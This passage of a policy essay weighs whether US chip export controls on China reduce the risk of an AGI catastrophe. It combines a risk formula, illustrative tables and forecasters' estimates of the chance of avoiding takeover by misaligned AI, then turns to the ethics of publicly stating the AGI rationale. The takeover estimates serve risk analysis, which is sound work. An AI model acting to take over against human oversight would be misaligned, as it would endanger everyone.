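Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less confident that such a standoff would be stable. States that lead in cyberwarfare have rarely done severe, targeted damage with it, and AI may make large projects harder to penetrate. If sabotage stopped working, a frightened state would have only missile strikes left. Restricting China's compute could make this happen sooner by leaving China with fewer AI systems to attack with. A state might also misjudge where its rival was training a dangerous model. Radar can detect a missile launch, but no signal shows as clearly that an AI project has become a threat.

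A Cold War precedent gives some reason to doubt that China would attack American data centres. Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so, although China was then far weaker. An attack on American data centres would be riskier, because China would be the weaker power and the United States has thousands of nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage is much more likely than open war, and Beijing would have less reason for either if an American developer had visibly paused.

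#### Taiwan

A war over Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, would probably stop production at the island's chip factories. An embargo that cuts China off from those chips reduces what it would lose from a shutdown. Nvidia relies on Taiwanese factories, so a war that stopped them but spared China's would hurt American AI far more than Chinese AI.

The forum participant who opposed the controls made a broader version of this argument. Governments usually reserve such severe trade restrictions for states they treat as outcasts, and fear of that treatment discourages aggression. If China already faces such restrictions in peacetime, it has less to lose by attacking Taiwan.

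Both arguments are plausible, but chips are a small part of any decision to invade Taiwan. Beijing's claim to the island is decades older than the AI industry, and an invasion could lead to war with the United States and end most of China's trade with rich countries. China also still uses many Taiwanese-made chips, including the ones it rents abroad. An embargo probably has little effect on the risk of war over Taiwan, though even a small increase in that risk would be serious. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more of its own chips, which would reduce what it stands to lose in such a war.

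#### Whether delay makes war less likely

Some theories of war imply the opposite. In 1958 the political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued that war between great powers is most likely when a rising, dissatisfied state draws level with the dominant one. If China is that state, slowing its AI development would keep it weaker for longer, which would delay the dangerous period and give the two governments more time to settle their disputes.

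This reply works best if AI adds to national power gradually. If AGI brings a sudden jump, the United States would gain power fastest, and the restrictions would make the shift larger. Chinese leaders might then decide that their position would only get worse. Japan faced a similar choice in 1941, when the United States cut off its main supply of oil, and it attacked the United States about four months later. An embargo on chips is much less likely to force a quick decision, because the chips China owns will keep working, whereas Japan was running out of oil and was already at war in China. The danger would be greatest if Chinese leaders believed both that AGI was close and that they could no longer catch up.

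## Combining the steps into one estimate

A reader could accept all the evidence so far and still not know whether to favour a restriction, because some of it counts for restricting China and some against. One way to reach a verdict is to put a number on each judgment and combine them:

Net reduction in risk =
(chance of a usable lead × chance the leader spends it on safety × risk removed if it does)
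− (chance of an agreement without restrictions × share of that chance lost × risk an agreement removes)
− added conflict risk

A lead is usable if the leader can slow down without its nearest rival, whether Chinese or American, overtaking it. The three factors in the first line are multiplied together, so the gain is zero if any of them is zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that a restriction has a 50 percent chance of producing a usable lead, that the leader has a 20 percent chance of using that lead for safety, and that doing so would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The gain is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.10, or 1 percentage point. Suppose also that the restriction lowers the chance of an agreement from 10 percent to 7 percent, and that an agreement would cut the risk by 25 points. The loss is 0.03 × 0.25, or 0.75 points. If the restriction adds no risk of conflict, it lowers the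 risk of catastrophe by 0.25 points, or one chance in 400.

Small changes reverse that result. All figures in the table are percentage points.

| Version of the example | From the lead | From the agreement | Added conflict risk | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | +1.0 | −0.75 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 10% chance the leader spends the lead on safety | +0.5 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 15% chance (break-even) | +0.75 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
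| Half a point of added conflict risk | +1.0 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| The lead makes an agreement more likely | +1.0 | +0.75 | 0 | +1.75 |

A restriction that raised the chance of a catastrophic war from 5 percent to 5.5 percent would add half a percentage point of conflict risk, which is a small amount. Delaying China could also make war less likely, as poppinfresh thought possible in 2022, and the conflict term would then count in favor of the restriction.

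The inputs also depend on one another. A government that would never make its companies use a lead for safety work probably wouldn't sign an agreement to slow down either, so someone who distrusts Washington should lower the chances of both. Halving them cuts the gain from the restriction to 0.5 points and the loss to about 0.38, so the gain is still slightly larger. The restriction does worst for a reader who expects American companies to waste a lead but thinks the two governments might well make a deal.

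The terms also overlap somewhat, since a lead matters less once an agreement is in force. Counting the first gain only in the 93 percent of cases without an agreement lowers the net benefit from 0.25 points to 0.18. That correction is much smaller than the uncertainty about any of the inputs.

### Using one forecaster's estimates

The hardest inputs to estimate are how much risk a well-used lead or an agreement would remove. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has made rough guesses for the strategies in *AI 2040*, assuming each begins in early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports Lifland's median estimates. "Takeoff" here means the time from AI that can automate coding to AI capable of taking over.

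| Strategy | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| D: race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 25% |
| C: the leading laboratory spends some of its lead | about 1.1 years | 40% |
| C+: domestic regulation and measures like export controls | about 1.5 years | 45% |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme | about 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| A: verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 72% |

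Compared with racing, C+ removes 20 points of risk and an international slowdown removes 47. With these figures instead of the illustrative ones, the restriction gains 2.0 points from the lead and loses 1.4 by making an agreement less likely, for a net benefit of 0.6. The restriction would break even if the leader had about a 14 percent chance of spending the lead on safety. This is almost the same as in the example because the break-even point depends on the ratio between the two estimates, which is similar even though both estimates are larger.

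Crediting a chip restriction with the whole difference between D and C+ overstates its effect, because much of that difference comes from domestic regulation. If a well-used lead removes only the 15 points between D and C, the net benefit falls to about 0.1 points and the break-even chance rises to 19 percent.

*AI 2040* gives estimates from five of its authors, who put the chance of an international slowdown at between 3 and 15 percent. Over that range, using C+ as the measure of a well-spent lead, the result runs from a gain of 1.6 points to a loss of 0.1. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, but he is confident that an international slowdown is much better than strategies B to D.

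People who disagree about the total danger may disagree less about how much a lead would help. Daniel Kokotajlo estimates a 90 percent chance that a full-speed race ends in a takeover, and Ryan Greenblatt estimates 45 percent. If the leader uses its lead to slow down for a few months, their estimates fall to roughly 70 and 20 percent, reductions of about 20 and 25 points. The comparison is loose because the estimates come from different parts of the project. Still, a reader can judge a restriction without first settling how dangerous AI is overall.

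*The current bottleneck is political will* uses Greenblatt's estimates to argue that political will accounts for most of the difference in risk between a race and an international slowdown, partly because it gives developers more time to apply safety techniques. In the illustrative example, raising the chance that the leader uses its lead for safety from 20 to 40 percent adds one percentage point. Chip restrictions alone would have to make a usable lead certain to achieve the same gain.

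### If a lead makes an agreement more likely

The second term assumes that restrictions make an agreement less likely. They might instead make one more likely, because an enforced tie favours the side that is behind, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out.

If the restriction raises the chance of an agreement from 10 to 13 percent, the second term becomes a gain of 0.75 points and the net benefit rises to 1.75 points. The restriction would then reduce the risk even if American companies wasted their entire lead.

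Washington might also give up less in a tie than the word suggests. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that under the *AI 2040* plan, the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep an advantage in compute. The two governments could bargain over the size of that advantage. A compute lead could therefore help bring about a deal, and the United States could keep part of that lead afterward.

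But that bargaining power depends on how much China needs the best chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the contest is also about how quickly AI spreads through an economy, and that smaller models can be valuable without the most advanced chips. If Beijing shares this view, a chip shortage gives it less reason to sign an agreement.

Restrictions may also have little effect on the chance of an agreement. In the *AI 2040* scenarios where talks fail, the obstacle is that the United States will not let China verify American compliance. A chip rule neither causes nor removes that problem. If the restriction does not reduce the chance of an agreement at all, the net benefit in the illustrative example is one percentage point, assuming no added conflict risk. That benefit would fall to zero if the restriction removed 40 percent of that chance.

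### Three readers

The next table applies the formula for readers with different expectations about AGI. The inputs are illustrative again.

| | AGI within about two years, American rival closest | AGI in five to ten years, China closest | Distant AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a usable lead | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Chance the leader spends it on safety | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Risk removed if it does | 5 points | 15 points | 10 points |
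| **Gain from the lead** | **0.10** | **2.70** | **0.20** |
| Chance of an agreement | 4% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of that chance lost | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Risk an agreement removes | 25 points | 25 points | 25 points |
| **Loss from the agreement** | **0.30** | **1.50** | **0.25** |
| **Added conflict risk** | **0.20** | **0.30** | **0** |
| **Net reduction in risk** | **−0.40** | **+0.90** | **−0.05** |

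If AGI arrives within two years, a new chip restriction would do little to reduce the risk, because it would mostly take effect too late and the nearest American rival would keep up the competitive pressure anyway. In *alesziegler's quick takes*, alesziegler goes further and argues for easing the controls if superintelligence is close, because the world would then need an immediate international pause and hostile steps would destroy the trust it requires. But Beijing's cool response to the offer of H200 chips suggests that easing controls may not build much trust.

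This reader would do better to push for a law that slows every American company. If such a law raised the chance of a usable lead to 50 percent and the chance of spending it on safety to 60 percent, the gain would be 1.5 points, most of it from the law. This assumes that the time available would still remove only five points of risk.

The AGI rationale is strongest for the second reader. According to Astral Codex Ten, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production, so controls could stay effective for most of the period that matters. There is also time to pass a law requiring companies to use their lead for safety. The chance that the leader does so must still be above 20 percent for controls to reduce risk, because they would also endanger an agreement that this reader considers more likely.

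If AGI is decades away, the result is close to zero, because neither a lead over China nor the chance of an early deal would matter much. The decision should then rest on other considerations, such as trade. China may well have its own advanced chips by the time AGI arrives, and an early agreement might not last that long. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades but that New START expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. TheZvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, considers superintelligence likely to come soon but says that anyone who disagrees should oppose a deal like the one in *AI 2040*.

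### Common errors

If a restriction sets China back by six months, how much risk it removes depends on what American developers do with that time. Supporters of restrictions sometimes overlook this and treat the slowdown itself as the benefit. Sabotaging China's programme would risk a war, and by Lifland's estimates it would stretch takeoff from about a year and a half to two or three years but raise the chance of avoiding a takeover only from 45 to 50 percent.

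Another error is to measure benefits against one baseline and harms against another. A supporter of export controls might compare China's present compute with what it would have if Nvidia could sell it anything, then say that the controls do no diplomatic harm because relations were already bad. An opponent might blame the controls for all the hostility since 2018 but credit them only with the few weeks of lead that the latest rule adds.

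The choice of baseline can reverse the answer. A simulation on the Effective Altruism Forum scored possible futures from 0 for human extinction to about 1 for a future in which an international project builds advanced AI. A race between the United States and China scored 0.754 on average. If the United States stood aside and let China build it alone, the average was 0.722, so racing looked better. But that comparison assumed the United States would do nothing except stand aside. If it also proposed a joint project with a 20 percent chance of success, the average rose to 0.774 and racing looked worse. On these figures, the proposal scores higher than racing if its chance of success is above about 13 percent.

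The same simulation shows how the value of an American victory can be confused with safety. Its author assumed a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if the United States won the race, 20 percent if China did, and 15 percent if China built advanced AI without a race. The United States won slightly more than half of the simulated races, so the average chance of catastrophe was about 15 percent with or without a race. Nearly all of racing's advantage came from the higher value the author put on a future led by the United States. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* calls this kind of argument for racing sloppy and says it works only if one chooses the inputs fairly carefully.

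Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for an American lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He warns that authoritarians could use superintelligence to conquer the world, and adds that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". A person can hold both views, but should count each benefit only once. Someone who regards a Chinese victory as a catastrophe can add a separate term for how much the restriction lowers the probability of that outcome, but the first term should then cover only the danger from haste.

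People also judge a small change in the controls as if it were the whole policy. Suppose a new rule raises the chance of a usable lead from 50 to 55 percent. With the other inputs from the first example, the gain is 0.1 points instead of 1.0. If the rule reduced the chance of an agreement by a relative 3 percent, it would still be slightly worthwhile, but a 4 percent reduction would erase the gain. If Beijing reacted as strongly to this rule as the example assumes it would to the whole policy, the loss would be more than seven times the gain.

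A policy change can also have effects beyond its immediate ones if it sets a precedent. *Selling H200s to China is unwise and unpopular* argues against letting China buy American chips after a fixed 18-month delay. American chips are improving faster than Chinese ones, so a fixed delay would let China buy chips further and further ahead of its own. China could soon buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, although no Chinese company plans to match the GB200, a leading Blackwell product, this decade. An estimate of the H200 decision's effect should therefore include the chance that Washington applies the same delay to later chips.

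## Whether to state the AGI rationale publicly

Someone who concludes that slowing China reduces the risk might still hesitate to say why, because the explanation could change what Beijing or Washington does. A supporter of the controls has four choices:

- state the AGI rationale;
- say nothing about motives;
- give another reason that the supporter also believes, such as keeping chips from China's military;
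- give a reason that the supporter does not believe.

An advocate plainly lies only by giving a reason they do not believe. But a true reason can mislead if listeners mistake it for the main one. One check is whether the advocate would still want the policy if the AGI rationale turned out to be wrong. If so, the stated reason was sufficient, and the advocate left out a further one. Otherwise, the advocate has let people misunderstand what the policy is for, even if every sentence was true.

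Connor Leahy and Gabe use a stricter standard in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They argue that hiding a belief is lying whenever it predictably leads people to believe something false, whatever the intention. They were criticising people who privately thought AGI development should stop but publicly backed milder policies that seemed more feasible.

In the most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter wrote that hiding a belief may be misleading, or even dishonest, but that most people would not call it a lie. The commenter also saw nothing dishonest in backing a second-best policy. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, provided they don't hide their preference for $20 when the subject comes up. Another commenter thought some people might be silent because they disagree, since not everyone who works on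 AI safety wants AGI development to stop.

The reply is right about the word "lie", but it doesn't settle whether misleading people is acceptable here. That depends partly on what officials and advocates concealed.

### What officials said and what they believed

The Commerce Department explained its October 2022 export controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military planning and track its own citizens. The department mentioned AI several times and openly intended to limit China's ability to develop AI for purposes that threatened American interests, but its statement of reasons did not mention AGI or the danger of a race.

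The previous month Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had announced that the United States would no longer settle for a relative advantage in certain technologies and would seek "as large of a lead as possible". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) quoted him in its report on the new rules, under a headline about controls that "take aim at China's AI and chip development". So anyone who followed the subject knew that Washington wanted to hold back Chinese AI, but the government said much less about why AI mattered so much.

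Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who worked on the controls, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that scaling laws had convinced him between 2018 and 2020 that computing power would be central to AI. (Scaling laws describe how models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute.) He arrived at the White House in 2021 with a small group who shared this view, including Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan. They justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking. Buchanan says everything in that justification was "completely true" and that the controls were a good policy whether or not AGI was coming.

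By his own account, Buchanan also believed the other reasons he gave, and would have supported the controls without the AGI argument. His account deserves some caution because he was judging his own policy three years later, when events seemed to have proved him right. The nuclear argument also seems too weak to justify the policy alone, because the United States designed most of its present warheads on computers far slower than one modern AI chip, though simulation matters more to a country that no longer tests its weapons, and China has not tested since 1996. Military AI and surveillance are better reasons and could probably justify something close to the 2022 rules.

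Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, has emphasised different motives for the US export controls at different times. In December 2022, speaking to The Signal (2022), he attributed them to a military balance that had shifted dramatically in Beijing's favour. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), he wrote that the US government had turned its attention to Chinese AI because officials were following scaling laws. The two explanations are compatible, since an official who expects compute to produce powerful AI will also expect it to produce powerful weapons.

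The most detailed history, *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis 2026), reports that Biden officials saw the restrictions as an essential tool for winning the race to AGI. The technology staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, assumed that AI capabilities would grow exponentially with compute, so they expected a small early restriction to have a large effect later. They settled on their approach in an internal paper in the summer of 2021 and had a first plan ready by the end of that year. The rules took almost another year because other departments disagreed about how far to go. The Treasury thought that China would catch up anyway and that the United States would have more leverage if Chinese AI still depended on American technology.

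Some people could approve the controls without believing in AGI. The Pentagon was worried about the Chinese military catching up. Chivvis reports that President Biden, who made the final decision, thought it was common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. The stated reason for the controls may therefore have been his real reason.

Wanting to win a race to AGI is also different from wanting to make the race less dangerous. Chivvis's account supports the first motive but contains almost nothing about the second. Buchanan comes closer to the second when he says that the best defence of a compute lead is that it "buys us time", and that a country which wastes the time gets "zero points". But he then talks about getting AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, not about making it safe. Some of the officials had worried about catastrophic risk from AI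 before they entered government, so safety may have influenced them, but the published accounts do not show that it did.

### Accusations of quiet influence

In *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), the socialist magazine Jacobin accused longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, of "quietly pressing the White House" for years to be more aggressive towards China. It named them as key players in the 2022 controls. Early in 2024, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* added that the controls gave every sign of having come from CSET. It described CSET as aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and noted that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, had funded CSET.

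The connection to CSET is real. Chivvis also reports that CSET had been developing proposals for export controls since the first Trump administration, and that its former director, Jason Matheny, and Chhabra both joined the White House. The word "quietly" is harder to defend, since Jacobin relied on public documents. Matheny had urged Congress in September 2020 to restrict exports of chip-making equipment, Buchanan had argued in Foreign Affairs that year that AI policy should focus on computing power, and Khan made the case for controls to the Senate in March 2021. In that testimony, Khan argued that democracies should lead in advanced chips and that the United States should look for ways to work with China to avoid "races to the bottom".

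Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed other parts of the 2023 article. One agreed that CSET had contributed a great deal and that the controls had raised tensions, but saw no evidence that the controls had devastated supply chains. The reader argued that China made perhaps a tenth of the world's chips, that most factories elsewhere had spare capacity, and that the fall in memory makers' profits looked like an ordinary downturn. The reader also pointed out that the article blamed the controls for both a shortage and a glut of chips.

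Others argued about whether Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, could fairly be called a longtermist. Some thought he could, because he had warned about existential risk and had led a national commission on AI that recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Others replied that plenty of people fear AI without being longtermists, and that Schmidt seemed to regard AI much as an earlier generation had regarded the atomic bomb, as a dangerous weapon that the United States should have before its rivals.

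In a 2024 forum discussion, one participant passed on a rumour that many policy specialists close to Open Philanthropy had been hawkish on China for years, but put the chance that it was true at about half and asked readers to treat it with great caution. By contrast, another participant remembered that CSET was known in its early years for showing that China was less advanced in AI than Washington believed, partly because its staff thought exaggerated fears were feeding an arms race. This participant found the export controls harder to classify, because they set China back without directly speeding up American AI. Neither account is good evidence of what the people who wrote the rules intended.

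### How the rationale became public

In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic explained how a lead over China could leave time for safety. He said he had long believed in keeping the United States ahead and that "this is just the first time I'm talking about it". But he had already argued publicly for stronger export controls. His essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published a few days before the interview, mentions that he had made the case for them a few weeks earlier. The link between controls and the danger of racing seems to have been new in the interview.

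The following month, Buchanan told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that the Biden administration had been laying a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office (the interview is excerpted in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*). In May 2026, Anthropic included the safety argument in its *2028* paper, but only as a secondary argument.

Supporters still choose their reasons to suit their audience. When Chhabra, by then at Anthropic, testified to the Senate in December 2025, he argued for chip controls on national security grounds. A company that openly publishes one argument can reasonably emphasise another before a foreign policy committee, because anyone can look up the published one.

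### The case for silence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011 for the risk of drawing attention to a dangerous idea, even one that is already public. One of his examples is a 1999 memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Similarly, an American official who announced that AGI would decide the balance of power might persuade Chinese leaders to start the race the official feared.

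One participant in the online debate about the 2022 rules thought it would be very valuable to convince Chinese officials that alignment was a serious problem, but also very risky, because the officials might come away believing that AGI was important and safety was not.

The attention hazard is real only if the audience does not already hold the belief, trusts the speaker enough to adopt it, and can act on it. Beijing can certainly act, by pooling its chips in one project or by spending more. It is less clear that Beijing would learn much from an explanation, because it could already see from the controls how much Washington valued AI chips. Miller raises the possibility that the controls made China's leaders value data centres more, which led state-owned companies to buy chips they did not need. Media reports suggested that as many as 80 percent of China's AI chips were idle. Miller calls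 the evidence that the controls were responsible weak, and bad management could explain the idle chips just as well. If the controls did have this effect, they created the attention hazard without anyone mentioning AGI.

Working AI models may also attract more attention than arguments about AGI. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared China to an army sharpening its swords and the United States to one that had just acquired a Gatling gun. An essay about why AGI matters would probably not have had the same effect.

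Another argument for silence is that stating the rationale could discredit Chinese AI safety researchers. If Americans publicly cite safety as a reason to deny China chips, a researcher in Beijing who warns about loss of control may appear to be repeating an American argument for containment. This is plausible, since Chinese critics called Amodei's slowdown plan a Cold War script. But Chinese scholars have kept meeting American ones throughout four years of controls, and there is little evidence that the rationale has harmed anyone's career. The risk probably depends more on the overall state of US-China relations than on what one company publishes.

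Openness could also reduce support for the policy in Washington. Helen Toner, who now leads CSET, told Rob Wiblin in 2025 that "China bad" was one of the few things American politicians could agree on, so they could support a policy that hurt China without agreeing on its purpose. Phenomenal World (2025) describes how the Biden administration used geopolitical rivalry to win support for expensive industrial policy after its social legislation had failed. A senator who wants to beat China to AGI might be less enthusiastic about controls meant to give American developers more time to be careful.

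Such coalitions are common. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people support the same decision for different reasons, and he argues that diverse societies could hardly function without such agreements. A member of the coalition can have an additional reason without deceiving the others, but it would be deceptive to conceal a purpose that would make them withdraw, such as slowing down American companies once the lead is large enough.

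Secrecy about timing is easier to justify than secrecy about motives. Chivvis reports that officials prepared the 2022 rules in relative secrecy so that China would not learn how far-reaching they were. The stockpiling that followed the leak of the 2024 memory controls shows the risk of early disclosure. A government can keep its plans confidential until it acts and then fully explain its reasons.

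### The case against silence

Leaving a motive unstated hides it only if others can't work it out. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The purpose of the chip rules was much easier to guess. Gregory Allen of CSIS published his analysis, "Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI", the same month the rules were issued.

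Outsiders could easily infer that Washington wanted to slow Chinese AI, but not that some supporters of the controls wanted to make a race less dangerous for both countries, because a government that only wanted to dominate China would have imposed much the same rules. Keeping quiet about AGI therefore hid the more reassuring motive. A participant in the 2022 debate asked how supporters planned to convince China that the controls were not just a geopolitical ploy to cripple its industry. Stating the AGI rationale is not enough to convince Beijing, since any government would prefer to describe its restrictions as a safety measure. But without the statement, Chinese leaders would not know what to look for if American developers did slow down.

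When a motive comes out later, people also wonder what else they were not told. The Jacobin articles suggest that even people who made most of their case in public can face this suspicion. The damage so far looks modest, as the controls survived the articles and became stricter. The greater harm may be to other people who share the concern. Leahy and Gabe complain that when safety advocates keep their real views to themselves, those who speak openly look like an extreme minority. People had told them many times that they were in the minority and that most of the AI safety community did not think all AGI progress should stop now. If everyone who wants a lead for the sake of safety talks only about the Chinese military, a legislator will reasonably conclude that nobody expects the lead to improve safety.

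#### Designing and trading the policy

Officials inherit the reasons their predecessors put on record. The stated reasons did not distort the 2022 rules much, because people who cared about AI compute helped to write them. Buchanan wishes the rules had restricted high-bandwidth memory earlier and measured chips differently, but he blames technical difficulty, not the public justification. Later officials had less to guide them. Toner thinks that the original strategy of restricting chip-making equipment was sound, that attention mistakenly shifted to the chips themselves, and that people have not agreed on what the controls should achieve. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* likewise warns that a policy without clear measures of success can drift.

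Export controls justified on grounds other than AGI can be loosened for reasons that do not address the AGI rationale. The Trump administration restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, in April 2025, reversed itself in July and then agreed to allow sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Nvidia had argued that the United States benefits when Chinese developers depend on American chips. That is a serious argument if the goal is for American companies to dominate the market, but it does not address the AGI rationale, which is about how much compute China has, whoever sells it. Controls justified by military use can be loosened in a similar way, because a seller can offer to check that its customers are civilians, and civilian companies are the ones most likely to build AGI.

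An official statement about AGI in 2022 probably would not have prevented the H20 deal. President Trump knew the argument about AI and national power and still wanted the sales. But a stated purpose would have given critics something to measure the deal against. It would also have raised the question of who was responsible for using the time gained by the controls. Buchanan says his administration was preparing for something its successors would have to handle, and successors are unlikely to reserve a lead for safety if nobody has told them that is its purpose.

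#### Negotiating and consenting

A government that wants a rival's help in avoiding a danger has to say what the danger is. When the two countries held AI talks in Geneva in 2024, according to Toner, Washington sent some of its best technical experts and Beijing sent specialists in dealing with Americans. She thinks the two governments agreed on very little about what AGI is, whether it is near or whether it would be dangerous. Amodei is sceptical about cooperation but told ChinaTalk that strong evidence of a danger to every country could change that. He said people who want a pause should make producing such evidence their main task. That evidence would have to be shared to persuade anyone else.

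But negotiation requires openness with Beijing, not necessarily with the public. In 1962 President Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey, and most Americans did not learn of the promise for years. Biden's staff thought that meeting Xi in Bali, five weeks after the chip rules came out, would let Biden explain the reasons for American actions in person. An administration could in principle tell Chinese leaders that it feared an AGI race while telling voters only about weapons.

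Citizens, however, also have a right to know the reasons. They are affected by the controls through lost sales and worse relations with China, and they would suffer from a war or a badly built AGI. The Commerce Department put the 2022 rules into force in October and accepted comments until December, so the public could respond only after the rules had taken effect, and only to the reasons it had heard. People who believe the controls are about missiles will ask whether they stop missiles. Unless they know that the controls are supposed to buy time for safety, they are unlikely to ask what American companies are doing with that time, which is the question that most needs an answer.

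A commenter on the Leahy and Gabe post gave an example from a Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that he had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and then asked about jobs. Altman answered about jobs, and spoke of "significant harm to the world" only after another witness pointed out that jobs were not his worst fear. The commenter called this a lie of omission. It might also have been a tactful answer to the question Altman was asked, but the senators learned less than they needed to regulate his company.

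### What philosophers say about hidden reasons

Henry Sidgwick gave the classic defence of hidden reasons in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. As a utilitarian, he judged actions by how much happiness they produce. Explaining an action publicly also has consequences, so he argued that it might be right to do something in secret that it would be wrong to recommend openly. He concluded that this doctrine should be kept fairly quiet for the same reason. On his view, whether to state the AGI rationale publicly depends on the consequences of stating it.

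In the earlier illustration of the formula for combining the steps, restricting China reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.25 percentage points. Suppose that announcing the AGI rationale has a 5 percent chance of provoking a Chinese crash programme, and that such a programme would add five points of risk. The announcement would then add 0.25 points of risk on average, cancelling the whole benefit. But if it also raises the chance that the American leader uses its lead for safety from 20 to 25 percent, because legislators and journalists know what to ask for, that reduces risk by 0.25 points. Raising the chance of an agreement from 7 to 8 percent would reduce it by another 0.25 points. All these numbers are guesses, but counting only the attention hazard could easily give the wrong answer.

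Bernard Williams objected to Sidgwick's approach even when the utilitarian calculation favoured it. He called it "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors, because a small class knows the real reasons for a policy and manages everyone else for their own good. This is uncomfortably close to the position of a few White House officials who understood scaling laws before most people had heard of them and were proud to have acted, in Buchanan's words, "before the whole world woke up".

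The comparison is not entirely fair, because colonial subjects could not vote their governors out, whereas Buchanan's group had to persuade the president and several hostile departments. If the group hid its reasons, it was also hiding them partly from a rival government, and few people think a country owes its rivals the same openness as its citizens. But a government cannot explain something to 340 million Americans without the Chinese government hearing it too.

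Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only while its principle stayed secret. The AGI rationale seems to pass this test, because the controls work by keeping chips out of China, and reading Amodei's explanation doesn't make the chips any easier for China to get. A plan to recruit anti-China politicians with talk of victory, while secretly intending to use the lead to slow American AI down, might fail, since it would collapse if the politicians heard about it.

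Kant added that a principle that passes the test, because it can be stated openly, is not necessarily just, since a sufficiently powerful state has no need to hide its intentions. One of his examples also resembles the attention hazard. If small states announced that they would attack any neighbour that grew too strong, the strong neighbour would strike first, so the announcement would bring on the danger they feared. The United States is the stronger party in AI and is withholding goods, not threatening an attack, but Chinese leaders might reason similarly if they heard that Washington meant to keep them permanently behind.

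John Rawls argued that people choosing the basic principles of a just society must assume that everyone will know them, which rules out Sidgwick's secret morality. This publicity requirement applies to an export rule only by analogy, because an export rule is not a basic principle. Rawls's later work on public reason is more useful here. He held that officials exercise power properly only if they sincerely believe that the reasons they would give in public are sufficient, and reasonably think that other citizens could accept them. People with very different views of AI can accept preventing nuclear proliferation and mass surveillance as reasons. An official who thought these reasons were enough to justify the controls met Rawls's standard without mentioning AGI, but one who considered them a convenient cover did not. This test is nearly the same as asking whether the official would still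 want the policy without the AGI rationale.

### What remains of the case for silence

Silence might have kept the AGI rationale from spreading for a while in 2022, but as of December 2026 anyone can read it, including people in China. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai has published an analysis of Amodei's policy essay, in which it covers his call for tighter chip controls and advises readers to consider Anthropic's position in the industry. If the chance that one more statement provokes a crash programme has fallen from 5 percent to 1 percent, the attention hazard in the example shrinks from 0.25 points to 0.05.

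Stating the rationale publicly still carries some risk, partly because a president who declared AGI decisive would tell Beijing more about American intentions than a company that benefits from the controls. The risk also depends on the wording. Saying that the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest gives a rival a reason to hurry. The rival would have less reason to hurry if the government said that a close race is dangerous for both countries and that it will use part of its lead to slow down, though Chinese leaders would want to see the slowdown happen. Governments also have good reasons to conceal when the next rule will take effect and what their most dangerous models can do, but they can keep both secret and still explain why they want a lead.

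The most widespread version of the argument leaves safety out. CSIS describes a strategy of pushing China back while speeding the United States towards AGI, based on the belief that the winner will found a "hundred-year dynasty". Chatham House says the controls aim to give the United States more time to advance its own AI capabilities. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that a general concern about the misuse of AI, common in 2021 and 2022, turned into a policy of keeping China from reaching AGI first. Because the AGI rationale is already public, people who support the controls for the sake of safety no longer protect a secret by staying silent, and they leave others to explain the policy as an attempt to win.

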